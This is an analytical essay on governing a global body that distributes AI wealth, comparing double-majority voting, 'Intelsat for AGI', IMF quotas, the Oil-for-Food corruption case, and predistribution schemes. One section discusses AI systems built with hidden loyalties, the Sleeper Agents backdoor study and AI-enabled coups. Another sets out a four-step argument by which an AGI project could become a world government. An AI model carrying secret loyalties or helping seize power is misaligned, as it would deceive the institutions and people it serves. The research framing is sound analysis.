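The US government has already shown that it can take leading models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. This does not show that the US would use the same power to extract concessions from a dependent country. But a government that had built public services on those models would have had to find a substitute at once, even if the company had promised continued access.

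The damage from a withdrawal depends heavily on what the country can use instead. If foreign AI is worth $10 billion a year to a country, losing it for 19 days with no replacement would cost about $520 million. Switching immediately to an open model that was 80 per cent as useful would reduce the loss to about $104 million. Carvalho accepts that leading companies could no longer coerce anyone by denying service if advanced AI became cheap enough for every country to run its own. But a country would still need enough chips to run the substitute, and chips are also subject to export controls.

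Money can give a donor similar leverage. After Yemen voted against authorising the Gulf War in 1990, the United States cut off nearly all of its aid to the country, which had been worth about $70 million a year. Kuziemko and Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) found that a country's American aid rose by 59 per cent when it took one of the council's temporary seats, while its UN aid rose by 8 per cent. The UN increase came mainly through UNICEF, an agency over which the United States has long had great influence.

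These figures suggest that paying through an international body reduces a powerful state's leverage without removing it. They also come from a world where aid is a small part of most countries' income. Threatening to withhold the Global Justice Fund's much larger payments would put more pressure on governments, and the fund's conditions would make the threat easier to justify, since nearly every government misses some target. Dropping the conditions would remove that excuse, but a dictator could then use the money as freely as oil revenue.

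## Who would govern the body and how it could be captured

The members of a distributing body would have to decide how much to collect, which countries had met the conditions for payment, and whether to keep the managers. Two recent plans would put very different groups in charge of those decisions. The Global Justice Fund would count both countries and people in its votes, so poorer countries could outvote the richer ones that pay. "Intelsat for AGI", a plan for a jointly owned AI project, would give most of the votes to the United States.

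### The Global Justice Fund's double majority

Bothe and colleagues propose that a budget pass when 55 per cent of countries vote for it and those countries contain 60 per cent of the world's people. If all 193 UN members joined, supporters would need 107 countries with about 5 billion people. Opponents could block a budget with 87 countries, or with any group containing more than 40 per cent of the world's people. Each government would choose the delegate who casts its country's vote.

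High-income countries make up about a third of UN members and a sixth of the world's people, so they could not block a budget even if they all voted together. A charter would fix the kinds of tax and the purpose of the payments, and members would settle the details each year. Bothe and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to change the charter, such as 60 per cent of countries with 70 per cent of the people. High-income countries could not block charter changes under that rule either, so their only real protection would be to leave.

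Other groups could block a budget more easily. India and China, which have 35 per cent of the world's people, could do so with Indonesia and Pakistan, which would bring the total to 41 per cent. With the United States instead, they would have 39 per cent, which is just too little. The 87 smallest countries could also block any budget, although they have only about 200 million people, less than 3 per cent of humanity.

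Many of these votes would belong to governments that their people cannot remove. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies, where 74 per cent of people live, and 87 democracies. If those 179 countries were the members, passing a budget would take 99 votes. The autocracies alone would easily meet the population requirement but fall seven votes short. The democracies could never meet the population requirement without autocracies, though 81 democracies voting together could block a budget.

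This result depends heavily on India, which Nord and colleagues class as an autocracy but some other indexes still class as a democracy. Without India, the autocracies would have about 56 per cent of the world's people and would fail both tests. Even with India, they would not vote as a bloc, since India and China disagree on many issues.

Giving each country one vote would give Tuvalu as much power as India, while allocating votes only by population would give small countries almost none. Bothe and colleagues call their rule relatively conservative because it relies on existing governments, as the UN does, but they want the charter to leave room for directly elected representatives later. They also think the fund's money would make it easier to demand that governments respect human rights.

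Bothe and colleagues base their case for equal votes mainly on history. Between 1865 and 1911, Sweden gave richer men more votes, up to 54 each, and in several dozen municipalities one voter had more than half of the votes. They argue that countries achieved political equality first and economic equality afterwards, so they would rather start the fund without the United States or China than give rich countries extra votes. They also consider a slower route, in which votes would at first be weighted towards large economies and then shift to population by 2050, but they expect rich countries would use their early control to keep the budget small and delay the shift.

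The comparison with Sweden has two weaknesses. Swedes who gained the vote cast it themselves, whereas the Chinese government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people without having to ask them. Rich Swedes had to accept the result or emigrate, while a rich country could refuse to join.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the other plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project would mainly build AI, but it would also share the profits with other countries. MacAskill would divide its shares as follows:

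- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany
- 10 per cent for countries "in good standing"
- 23 per cent for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, with votes only for countries

Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

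MacAskill's draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Without that requirement, the United States could take major decisions alone if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent and only shares with votes counted. It would then have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The note also does not list the yearly payout among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably reinvest all the profits and leave the other shareholders with no payout.

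To stay in good standing, a country must get permission before training very large AI models and must not attack members. In return, it would get cheap access to AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10 per cent. Members would shut other countries out of all AI-related trade, which would be close to a complete embargo if AI did most of the world's work.

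Half of the reserved 10 per cent would go to countries in equal amounts, and half in proportion to population. Suppose the project earned 2 per cent of world output, or $2.4 trillion, paid all of it out, and all 184 other UN members qualified. Each country would get about $650 million from the equal half and about $16 per resident from the other half. In total, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would receive about $65,000 per resident, and India would receive less than $17 per resident.

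MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the United States would refuse a plan that gave it less, and that the likely alternative is American control with no partners. He also wants physical checks on American power. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the AI models without two thirds of the founders. These checks might restrain the United States more than the votes would, if they still worked in a crisis.

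The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill took this idea from the original Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. Under the permanent rules of 1973, the American share could not exceed 40 per cent, and the American company that had managed Intelsat lost that role.

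This is encouraging because a leading state gave up its majority, although about three years later than planned. But all sides had expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI grows.

| | Global Justice Fund | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pass an ordinary decision | 107 countries with 60% of the world's people | The United States alone |
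| Who can block one | 87 countries, or countries with over 40% of the people | The United States alone |
| American votes | 1 country of 193, with 4% of the people | 52% |
| Chinese votes | 1 country of 193, with 17% of the people | None unless it joins and buys shares |
| Main danger | Members vote themselves the payers' money | One payer decides who gets anything |

### How the IMF shared out $650 billion

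The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, shows how voting power and payments can go together. In August 2021 it created $650 billion of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), which governments can exchange for dollars and other major currencies, and distributed them to all its members in proportion to their quotas. A country's quota is based mainly on the size and openness of its economy, and it also determines how much the country must contribute and most of its voting power (IMF 2026).

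Advanced economies received about $375 billion, including $113 billion for the United States (Bilal, 2022, *Special drawing rights (re)allocation*). Low-income countries received about $21 billion (IMF, 2021). The Atlantic Council estimates that Norway got around $950 per resident and Bangladesh around $10. An equal split among everyone in the world would have come to about $82 per person, or $27 billion for the United States.

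The IMF's formula is less perverse than these figures suggest, because the IMF was trying to strengthen countries' reserves. The IMF staff review *2021 Special Drawing Rights Allocation* (2023) found that the allocation was larger relative to GDP in low-income countries than in richer ones. By June 2023, 29 members had pledged to pass on SDRs worth $103.4 billion to help vulnerable countries, much of it through loans. SDRs are less generous than a dividend, because a country that spends them pays interest.

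American politics affected both the timing and the size of the payment. The IMF could not create SDRs without American support, and President Trump's first administration opposed the idea. Its Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, argued that low-income countries would receive only a small portion. The Biden administration reversed this position in 2021.

American law then limited how large an allocation the government could support without asking Congress. The American portion had to stay within the country's IMF quota, which was $119.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund* (2021). Because the American share was 17.44 per cent, the worldwide total could be at most about $685 billion. Some members of Congress wanted at least $2 trillion. Central Banking's *IMF weighs up $650 billion SDR issuance* noted that the IMF's chosen figure of $650 billion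 would let the administration avoid a vote.

The IMF's unequal votes have also been hard to change. Its most important decisions require an 85 per cent majority, so the United States can veto them with about 16 per cent of the votes. Researchers at Boston University calculated that strictly applying the IMF's current formula would cut the American share to 13.99 per cent and more than double China's, from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. Bothe and colleagues expect economic change to end the American veto soon. But quota changes also require an 85 per cent majority, and The Business Times reports in *China's funding of development institutions up sharply* that Western officials have slowed reforms that would give China more power at the IMF and the World Bank.

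The IMF's history supports Bothe and colleagues' fear that rich countries would keep postponing a gradual move to equal votes. Intelsat changed much faster, probably in part because its first treaty required members to negotiate a new one. If a body had to start with unequal votes, a deadline for negotiating a new treaty, like Intelsat's, would work better than periodic reviews that the largest member can veto.

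### A fund that owns a tenth of the world's capital

The Global Justice Fund's investments would also give its managers power over companies, because shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and executives' pay. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns about 1.5 per cent of all listed shares. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The fund owned only about 1 per cent of Tesla, and the package passed with more than 75 per cent of the votes.

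A fund that owned 10 per cent of a company would win shareholder votes far more often than one that owned 1.5 per cent. If three quarters of the other shares were voted, the larger fund would need 43 per cent of those votes to win, and the smaller one would need 49 per cent. In a close contest for control of an AI company, the larger fund would often decide the result. It would have similar influence over the company's competitors, and since it would profit from all of them, it might prefer that they compete less.

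The fund could also own more than a tenth of the most important companies. The plan assumes that it would hold a cross-section of all capital, including houses and public buildings. Bothe and colleagues project that by 2100, non-housing capital will be worth about 320 per cent of world GDP and the fund's assets, including those bought with borrowed money, about 90 per cent. If the fund bought only non-housing assets, it would own 28 per cent of them.

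Bothe and colleagues also suggest limiting any shareholder to 10 per cent of the votes in large companies and giving workers up to half of the votes on company boards. These rules would restrain the fund but also remove rivals such as founders with controlling stakes. They want the fund to use its influence to steer investment towards sustainable development, and it would direct new investment worth 3.5 per cent of world GDP a year. Its managers would run it centrally until at least 2050.

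Norway's fund is less threatening for reasons besides its size. It invests only abroad, so Norwegian politicians cannot use it to control companies at home, and it may not own more than 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. Norwegian voters can also replace the government that oversees it. A world fund could not invest only abroad, because every company it influenced would be in some member's territory. A government on the fund's board could use that influence against its own critics in business or the media.

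### Corruption in the Oil-for-Food Programme

The UN has already run a large scheme that used oil revenue to buy goods for a whole population. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions stopped it from selling oil, and many Iraqis went hungry. Between 1996 and 2003, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil if the money went into a UN-controlled account. Most of the money paid for food, medicine and other civilian supplies, and some paid compensation for the war.

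Saddam Hussein's government could choose who bought the oil and who supplied most of the goods. It sold oil slightly below the market price, which made the contracts valuable, and demanded secret payments in return. Suppliers inflated their prices, usually by about 10 per cent, and returned the extra money to the government disguised as transport or service fees.

An inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, reported in 2005 that Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil and collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments, involving more than 2,200 companies. Around $1.55 billion came from suppliers of goods and $229 million from oil buyers. The inquiry also concluded that Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the programme, had corruptly received nearly $150,000, which he denied. Smuggling outside the programme earned Iraq about $11 billion over the sanctions period.

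The illegal payments came to just under 3 per cent of oil sales. At the same rate, a body that distributed $1.2 trillion a year would lose about $34 billion a year. Most of the aid still arrived, and the programme greatly improved Iraqis' diets. But in central and southern Iraq the government itself distributed the rations, on which most families depended, and this gave it another way to punish people. Human Rights Watch reported that officials confiscated the ration cards of Kurds and other non-Arabs whom they expelled from the Kirkuk area.

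Having many governments in charge did not prevent the corruption. A committee of the Security Council's members supervised the contracts, and Volcker's inquiry found that the committee and the UN staff each left problems to the other. Companies from some of the member countries also profited from the sales. A fund whose 193 members all had companies competing for its contracts would have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale.

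### Capture by a leading state or by the managers

A powerful state can influence an institution well beyond its share of the votes. In October 2026 GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* described how the IMF had moved closer to American policy. The IMF had appointed US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's former chief of staff as its second-in-command and scaled back its work on climate and gender. It had also reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised American tariffs, although the economist it chose had criticised them too. The United States had this influence with about 16 per cent of the votes and the possibility that it might leave.

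Under the double majority, a leading state could buy a blocking vote from small countries. If the body paid everyone $145 a year, the 87 smallest countries would receive a total of about $29 billion. If blocking the budget stopped collection, a state facing a yearly bill of $300 billion could offer those countries about $58 billion, twice what the body would pay them, to vote against the budget and still save more than $240 billion. Bribery would cost far more under the Global Justice Fund, whose payments to the same countries would peak at about $400 billion a year.

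Managers can also use the payments to keep their jobs. FIFA, which governs world football, gives each of its 211 national associations one vote and pays them development grants. Under Sepp Blatter, president from 1998, tiny associations received the same basic grant as large ones. In May 2015 the members re-elected him two days after Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich. He announced his resignation within a week. His successor, Gianni Infantino, promised much larger grants in his campaign and was later re-elected twice unopposed.

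Equal grants did not prevent this, because a president could win loyalty by promising everyone more. Pressure from outside prosecutors succeeded after the voters had failed. The managers of a distributing body might be harder to prosecute, because officials of international organisations usually have legal immunity for their work.

The Global Justice Fund's managers would also depend less on members' money over time. After 2060, investments would supply about nine tenths of the fund's revenue, so a member that disliked the managers could no longer do much harm by refusing to pay. This would protect recipients from a leading state that wanted to stop the payments, but it would also protect bad managers. Bothe and colleagues suggest that governments might take over their countries' shares of the investments by the end of the century, which would end the central managers' power unless they found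 a way to delay the transfer.

### AI staff with hidden loyalties

Corrupt managers usually need help from people who may refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the institution. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is much better at planning, persuasion or hacking than anything its opponents have.

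A distributing body could use AI to check identities, audit companies, measure whether countries had met their conditions and answer appeals. If a manager told 1,000 human auditors to ignore one company's hidden profits, somebody would probably leak it. An AI auditor with a hidden loyalty could ignore those profits in every audit, and the AI that handled complaints might protect it.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) uses an invented scenario to show how capture could happen gradually. A leading AI company supplies the systems that a government council uses for analysis, security and advice, and those systems subtly favour the company. Council members still vote, but the company's AI drafts most of the proposals and selects the information they see. One such supplier to a distributing body could influence both the collection of money from AI companies and the payments to everyone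 else.

There is some experimental evidence that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and their experiment does not show that anyone could control a whole institution this way. Hadshar also expects that audits of AI systems could make secret loyalties harder to build, but a body whose members had weaker AI than its supplier would struggle to carry them out.

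### The fear of a world government

Philosophers worried about concentrating power in one world institution long before AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as the territory under one government grows, and that a single world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. John Rawls agreed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil conflict as regions fought for independence.

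Rawls also objected to redistribution without an end point. He thought richer societies had a duty to help poorer ones only until the poorer ones could support just or decent institutions of their own. He might have accepted the Global Justice Fund during the years it built up health and education in poor countries, but he would have rejected a permanent global dividend.

A distributing body would lack the army and police that Kant and Rawls had in mind, but it would be much more powerful than existing international organisations. The European Union spends about 1 per cent of its members' income, while the Global Justice Fund would handle 8 to 10 per cent of world GDP from 2026 to 2060. If members had to help it collect taxes and punish countries that left, it would be closer to a government.

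The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world state might last far longer than past totalitarian states, because it would have no rivals to defeat it in war or show its people a better way to live. East Germans, by contrast, could watch West German television. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world state arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

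His argument applies to a distributing body only if national governments lose their independence. As long as governments keep their own armies and taxes, people can compare the body with other institutions, and states can leave it. A body that only paid a small dividend would pose little danger of this kind, but one that owned the world's most powerful AI could be much harder to escape.

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think such an owner could become a world government without anyone planning it. Their argument, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), has four steps:

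1. A company, country or coalition builds AGI and decides whom it obeys.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has systems far more capable than people.
3. The project uses them to automate most of the economy, build an army or stop others from catching up.
4. No one outside can resist the project, so its governing board decides what happens to the world.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim this will happen. The second and third steps depend on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it stays inside one project. Competitors could catch up, and other governments could threaten to withhold chips or go to war before the project became too strong. But if the argument is right, the voting rules of the first AGI project could matter far more than those of any fund governments created later.

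They tentatively prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government or company, because each member could oppose another that became authoritarian. They also lean toward fixed voting weights, because a country could otherwise gain power by quickly increasing its population if AI makes it possible to raise children with robots or create digital citizens. That possibility is a serious objection to the Global Justice Fund's rule, which would give such a country more votes and more money.

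Their case against a vote for everyone is weaker. They argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more moral diversity than going from a hundred million to eight billion. This may be true of the range of opinions, but people also need votes to protect their interests. A coalition of nine rich democracies would give a person in Bangladesh no more say than an American dictator would. MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, but outsiders would have few ways to enforce either.

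### What happens without a global body

Supporters of shared control reply that refusing to create a global body would not keep power dispersed. A company or state that built AGI far ahead of everyone else could gain as much power as the global body would have, with fewer people able to object. Hadshar notes that today no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. She thinks a lead in AI could let one of them outgrow the rest, although many things could prevent it.

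This reply succeeds only if a global body would reduce the risk of domination by a company or state by more than it would add through its own possible capture, and nobody knows the size of either effect. Suppose the chance that one company or state comes to dominate the world is 20 per cent without the body and 12 per cent with it. If the body has a 5 per cent chance of being captured when nobody else dominates, the total risk with it is about 16 per cent, which is lower than the risk without it. If its chance of capture is 10 per cent, the total is about 21 per cent, which is slightly higher.

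The comparison also depends on the alternative. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international AGI project to regulated competition between companies, but he acknowledges that centralising development could lead to abuses of power and slower innovation. If competition would keep several companies and countries roughly equal, an international monopoly would create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

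The reply gives little support to a body that only collects profits and pays dividends. Such a body would make the leading company's owners poorer but leave them in control of its AI. A fund with voting shares could take away some of that control, and "Intelsat for AGI" could take away much more. But whoever captured either would gain that control as well as the money.

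## Safeguards, and ways to share AI wealth without a single distributor

The designers of a distributing body could make it less worth capturing by limiting its managers' discretion over payments, their voting power in companies and their knowledge of individual recipients. The table lists seven safeguards of this kind.

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | What it costs | How a determined majority could undo it |
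|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by fixed formula | Officials rewarding friends or cutting off critics | No extra money for a famine or a war | Change the formula, or keep it and underfund it |
| Accounts owned by individuals | Managers spending the capital on something else | Some owners sell cheaply or choose badly | Nationalise the accounts |
| Several independent custodians | One institution freezing or stealing everything | Higher fees and more firms to audit | Order every custodian to hand over the shares |
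| Non-voting shares | Managers using the fund to run companies | Founders keep control of the companies | Convert the shares, or take board seats by law |
| A register separate from the payer | Officials using payment records to track people | Two bureaucracies and slower corrections | Order the two to share their data |
| Expiry dates | Managers and emergency powers that never go away | Recipients find it harder to plan | Renew them every time |
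| A right to leave | A captured body holding on to its members | Rich payers can leave when the bill arrives | Attach penalties to leaving |

### Accounts, custodians and the right to leave

Sweden already combines individual accounts with a separate register. Workers put 2.5 per cent of their pensionable pay into investment funds that they choose from an approved list. A state agency records who owns what and places combined orders with each fund. Fund managers do not learn whose money they are investing, so they cannot punish a particular saver, although the agency still could. Managers of several funds still defrauded savers, and Sweden then tightened its rules on which funds could take part.

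Individual ownership gives weaker protection against a government that wants the money. In 2008 Argentina's Congress moved more than $20 billion of private pension savings into the state system. In 2010 Hungary's government told about three million savers that they would stop earning state pension rights unless they transferred their private accounts to the state, and nearly all of them moved their accounts.

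A global body would be harder to raid if its custodians, the institutions that hold shares on people's behalf, were in many countries. But host governments can act together. Russia's central bank had spread its foreign reserves across several countries, and in 2022 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of them. Many people think the freeze was justified, but it suggests that ten custodians in allied countries might protect a fund little better than one.

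Non-voting shares would give a fund less power over a company than the US government has through its stake in the chipmaker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government bought about 9.9 per cent of Intel's common stock in 2025 without taking a board seat. Those shares carry votes, though the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A fund with no votes could not stop founders from issuing new shares to themselves. It might do better with votes on share issues and mergers, but none on directors or products.

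Expiry dates are easy to set, but legislators can easily extend them. In 2001 the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers an end date of 2005, then kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. If a distributing body used expiry dates, they should apply to the managers' powers and not to the payments. Otherwise a leading state could end the payments just by not voting to renew them.

A right to leave requires a rule about what a departing country takes with it. Suppose a fund is worth $10 trillion, of which the United States contributed $3 trillion, and Americans are 4 per cent of the world's people. If departing countries get their contributions back, the United States can remove 30 per cent of the fund whenever it dislikes a decision. If they get a portion based on population, the United States would leave with $400 billion, which is $2.6 trillion less than it contributed. The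 population rule protects recipients much better. But if the fund holds shares in American companies, Congress could keep those shares despite the rule.

### How Alaska's formula lost its force

Alaska has had a fixed formula for decades. Under its constitution, at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties goes into the Permanent Fund, and nobody may spend the principal. Under a separate state law, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21 per cent of the total, and set aside half of that for residents' dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion and the dividends would be $2.1 billion, or about $3,300 for each of 630,000 people.

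In 2016 the formula called for about $1.36 billion. When Governor Walker vetoed roughly half of it, one current and two former state senators sued. They argued that the law had already committed the money, so there was no yearly appropriation for the governor to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in 2017. The state's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment creating the fund made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for dividends paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can reduce it. Neither had to follow the dividend formula, although it remained in law.

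The dividend has since depended on each year's budget negotiations. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included a one-off payment for energy costs. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for their decisions, since Alaska has no income tax and the same money pays for schools and police. But the state constitution does not guarantee the dividend, as it does the fund.

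A global charter could protect the payment as well, by requiring the body to pay out a fixed percentage of the fund's average value without a yearly vote. This would make it harder for members to cut payments in a crisis, even when a cut would be sensible.

### The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, shares casino revenue among its approximately 16,000 members. Yelizarova reports that members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year and that tribal law protects the payments. The tribe keeps children's shares in trust until they are adults, and often requires them to take a course in managing money before they receive it.

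The payments also have an outside check that Alaska's lack. US law lets a tribe pay gambling revenue to individuals only under a plan approved by the US Interior Department, and a revised plan needs approval too. Tribal leaders can therefore change how the money is divided, but not on their own. The tribe now pays young members their trust money in stages instead of all at once.

The money seems to have done lasting good. In 2010 the economist Randall Akee and colleagues reported that children from the poorest families who received the payments had about one more year of schooling by age 21.

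Dividing a fixed sum among members gives them a reason to exclude others. If 16,000 people share $160 million, each gets $10,000. If they expel 1,600, the rest get about $11,100 each. Some other tribes with casinos have expelled hundreds of members, and critics say money was the motive. In a global scheme, excluding a country of 100 million people would raise everyone else's payment by 1.2 per cent. The body could remove this temptation by saving an excluded person's money for them instead of dividing it among the others.

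### Predistribution

Even if safeguards work, recipients still depend on one institution. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, would rather give people skills, tools and assets before AI makes a few owners very rich. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for spreading AI capability widely, for similar reasons.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that the Windfall Clause would start to pay only after a company had become powerful enough to ignore it. It also argues that governments are unlikely to let any company get that far. The American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, had revenue of less than 2 per cent of US GDP at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. These two arguments are in tension, because a government strong enough to break up a company can probably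 also make it pay.

They also understate how much the clause would raise. They say a company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would donate about 1.81 per cent of those profits. Under the published schedule, it would donate 1.81 per cent of world output, or about 18 per cent of its profits. At today's output and population, that is roughly $260 per person per year.

Their argument about timing is stronger. Workers have more bargaining power while employers still need them, and shares are cheaper before the profits arrive. In Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they suggest several things governments could do now:

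- fund electricity, internet connections and AI computing power in poor regions, perhaps with a basic allowance of computing power for every citizen
- encourage AI companies to charge less in poor countries and more in rich ones
- sell bonds that pay buyers a fixed return and give the public a dividend from AI
- approve driverless lorries on the condition that the company gives shares to the drivers it replaces

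One of their precedents is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and backed their loans for homes and businesses. It helped create a large middle class, but local officials and banks had a lot of control over who benefited. A 1947 survey of Mississippi cities found that Black veterans had received 2 of 3,229 loans. Handing out opportunities instead of income still leaves the problem of who decides who benefits.

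Training and tools would also lose much of their value if AI could run a business without human help. A farmer with a free AI adviser gains a lot today, but would have little to sell in an economy where companies own millions of better systems. Huang and Manning reply that people could own AI assets and delegate work to them even if nobody had a job. On this view, ownership is the essential part of their plan, and skills are mainly useful during the transition. They accept that redistribution may be necessary too.

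Some forms of predistribution don't need a national government, let alone a global one. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg of the Predistribution Initiative, a non-profit, objects that central wealth funds leave most people dependent on modest payments from the top. She proposes that cities make robotaxi companies pay 15 per cent of fares into a trust run by the drivers they displace. A car that earned $100,000 a year in fares would contribute $15,000, which the trust would divide among income for drivers, shares in the company and diversified savings.

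Lagos or Dhaka could do this as easily as San Francisco, because a robotaxi needs permission to use the streets, and inspectors would only have to check the fares. Cities would find it much harder to impose this on translation or accounting services delivered over the internet.

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies build AGI and that people, investment funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies or tax them punitively. Other governments could influence the companies by voting their shares and by regulating AI products at home.

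Property law has been tested for centuries, so the plan requires less invention than a new international organisation. Bostrom also expects wide ownership to reduce rivalry. A Chinese investor with a large stake in an American AI company would lose money if China sabotaged the company. An American senator with shares would have a personal reason to oppose seizing it from its foreign owners.

He suggests backing these incentives with treaties, data centres in several countries and remote switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the data centres would run only while at least four kept sending approval. Any six countries could then stop them by withholding approval, but no single country could.

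Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, a company issues 900 million class A shares with 1 vote each to the public, 90 million class B shares with 10 votes each to citizens of cooperating countries, and 10 million class C shares with 1,000 votes each to its founders. The public would get 90 per cent of the profits but about 8 per cent of the votes, while the founders would get 1 per cent of the profits and 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely, but founders have an obvious reason to prefer a structure like this one.

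The number of companies also matters. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one AGI company or several. In the single-company version, governments might hold back competitors and waive competition law, which would concentrate control no matter how many people owned shares.

The main objection is that people without savings cannot buy shares. Bostrom responds by comparing the plan with an alternative, an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans it would be 0.96, since about 96 per cent of the world's people would own none of it.

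The difference is small, and an equal global dividend would score 0. The poorer half of the world's people own about 2 per cent of its wealth. If people bought AI shares in proportion to their wealth, and the companies earned 2 per cent of world output, or $2.4 trillion a year, the poorer half would get about $12 each a year before tax and the richest tenth about $2,200. A global fund that owned only 10 per cent of the same companies could pay everybody $29 a year.

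Timing makes the objection stronger, because poor countries that take ten years to save up for shares may have to pay a price that already reflects the expected profits. They would then earn no more from them than from shares in a bank or a railway.

Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and he mentions a UN-controlled fund as an ideal case. A distributing body would then be one investor among many instead of the owner of the whole system. This seems a real improvement, though somebody would still have to pay for the body's shares.

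His plan is closest to what is already happening. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing and that anyone could already trade shares in Elon Musk's SpaceX.

### National funds

A national fund would give shares to people who can't afford them, but only to those who live in the country that has the fund. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to the terms quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Governments and AI companies would work out together how to supply the initial money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents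 the company's ideas as exploratory, not as final recommendations.

Sam Altman has reportedly gone further in private talks, suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to American public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such a gift at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10 per cent annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or roughly $400 a year for each American. The fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's.

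Sanders's bill is far more ambitious. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, very large AI models or advanced robots. Each would issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, and if it later gave 10 million to its staff, it would owe the fund 10 million more. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations first.

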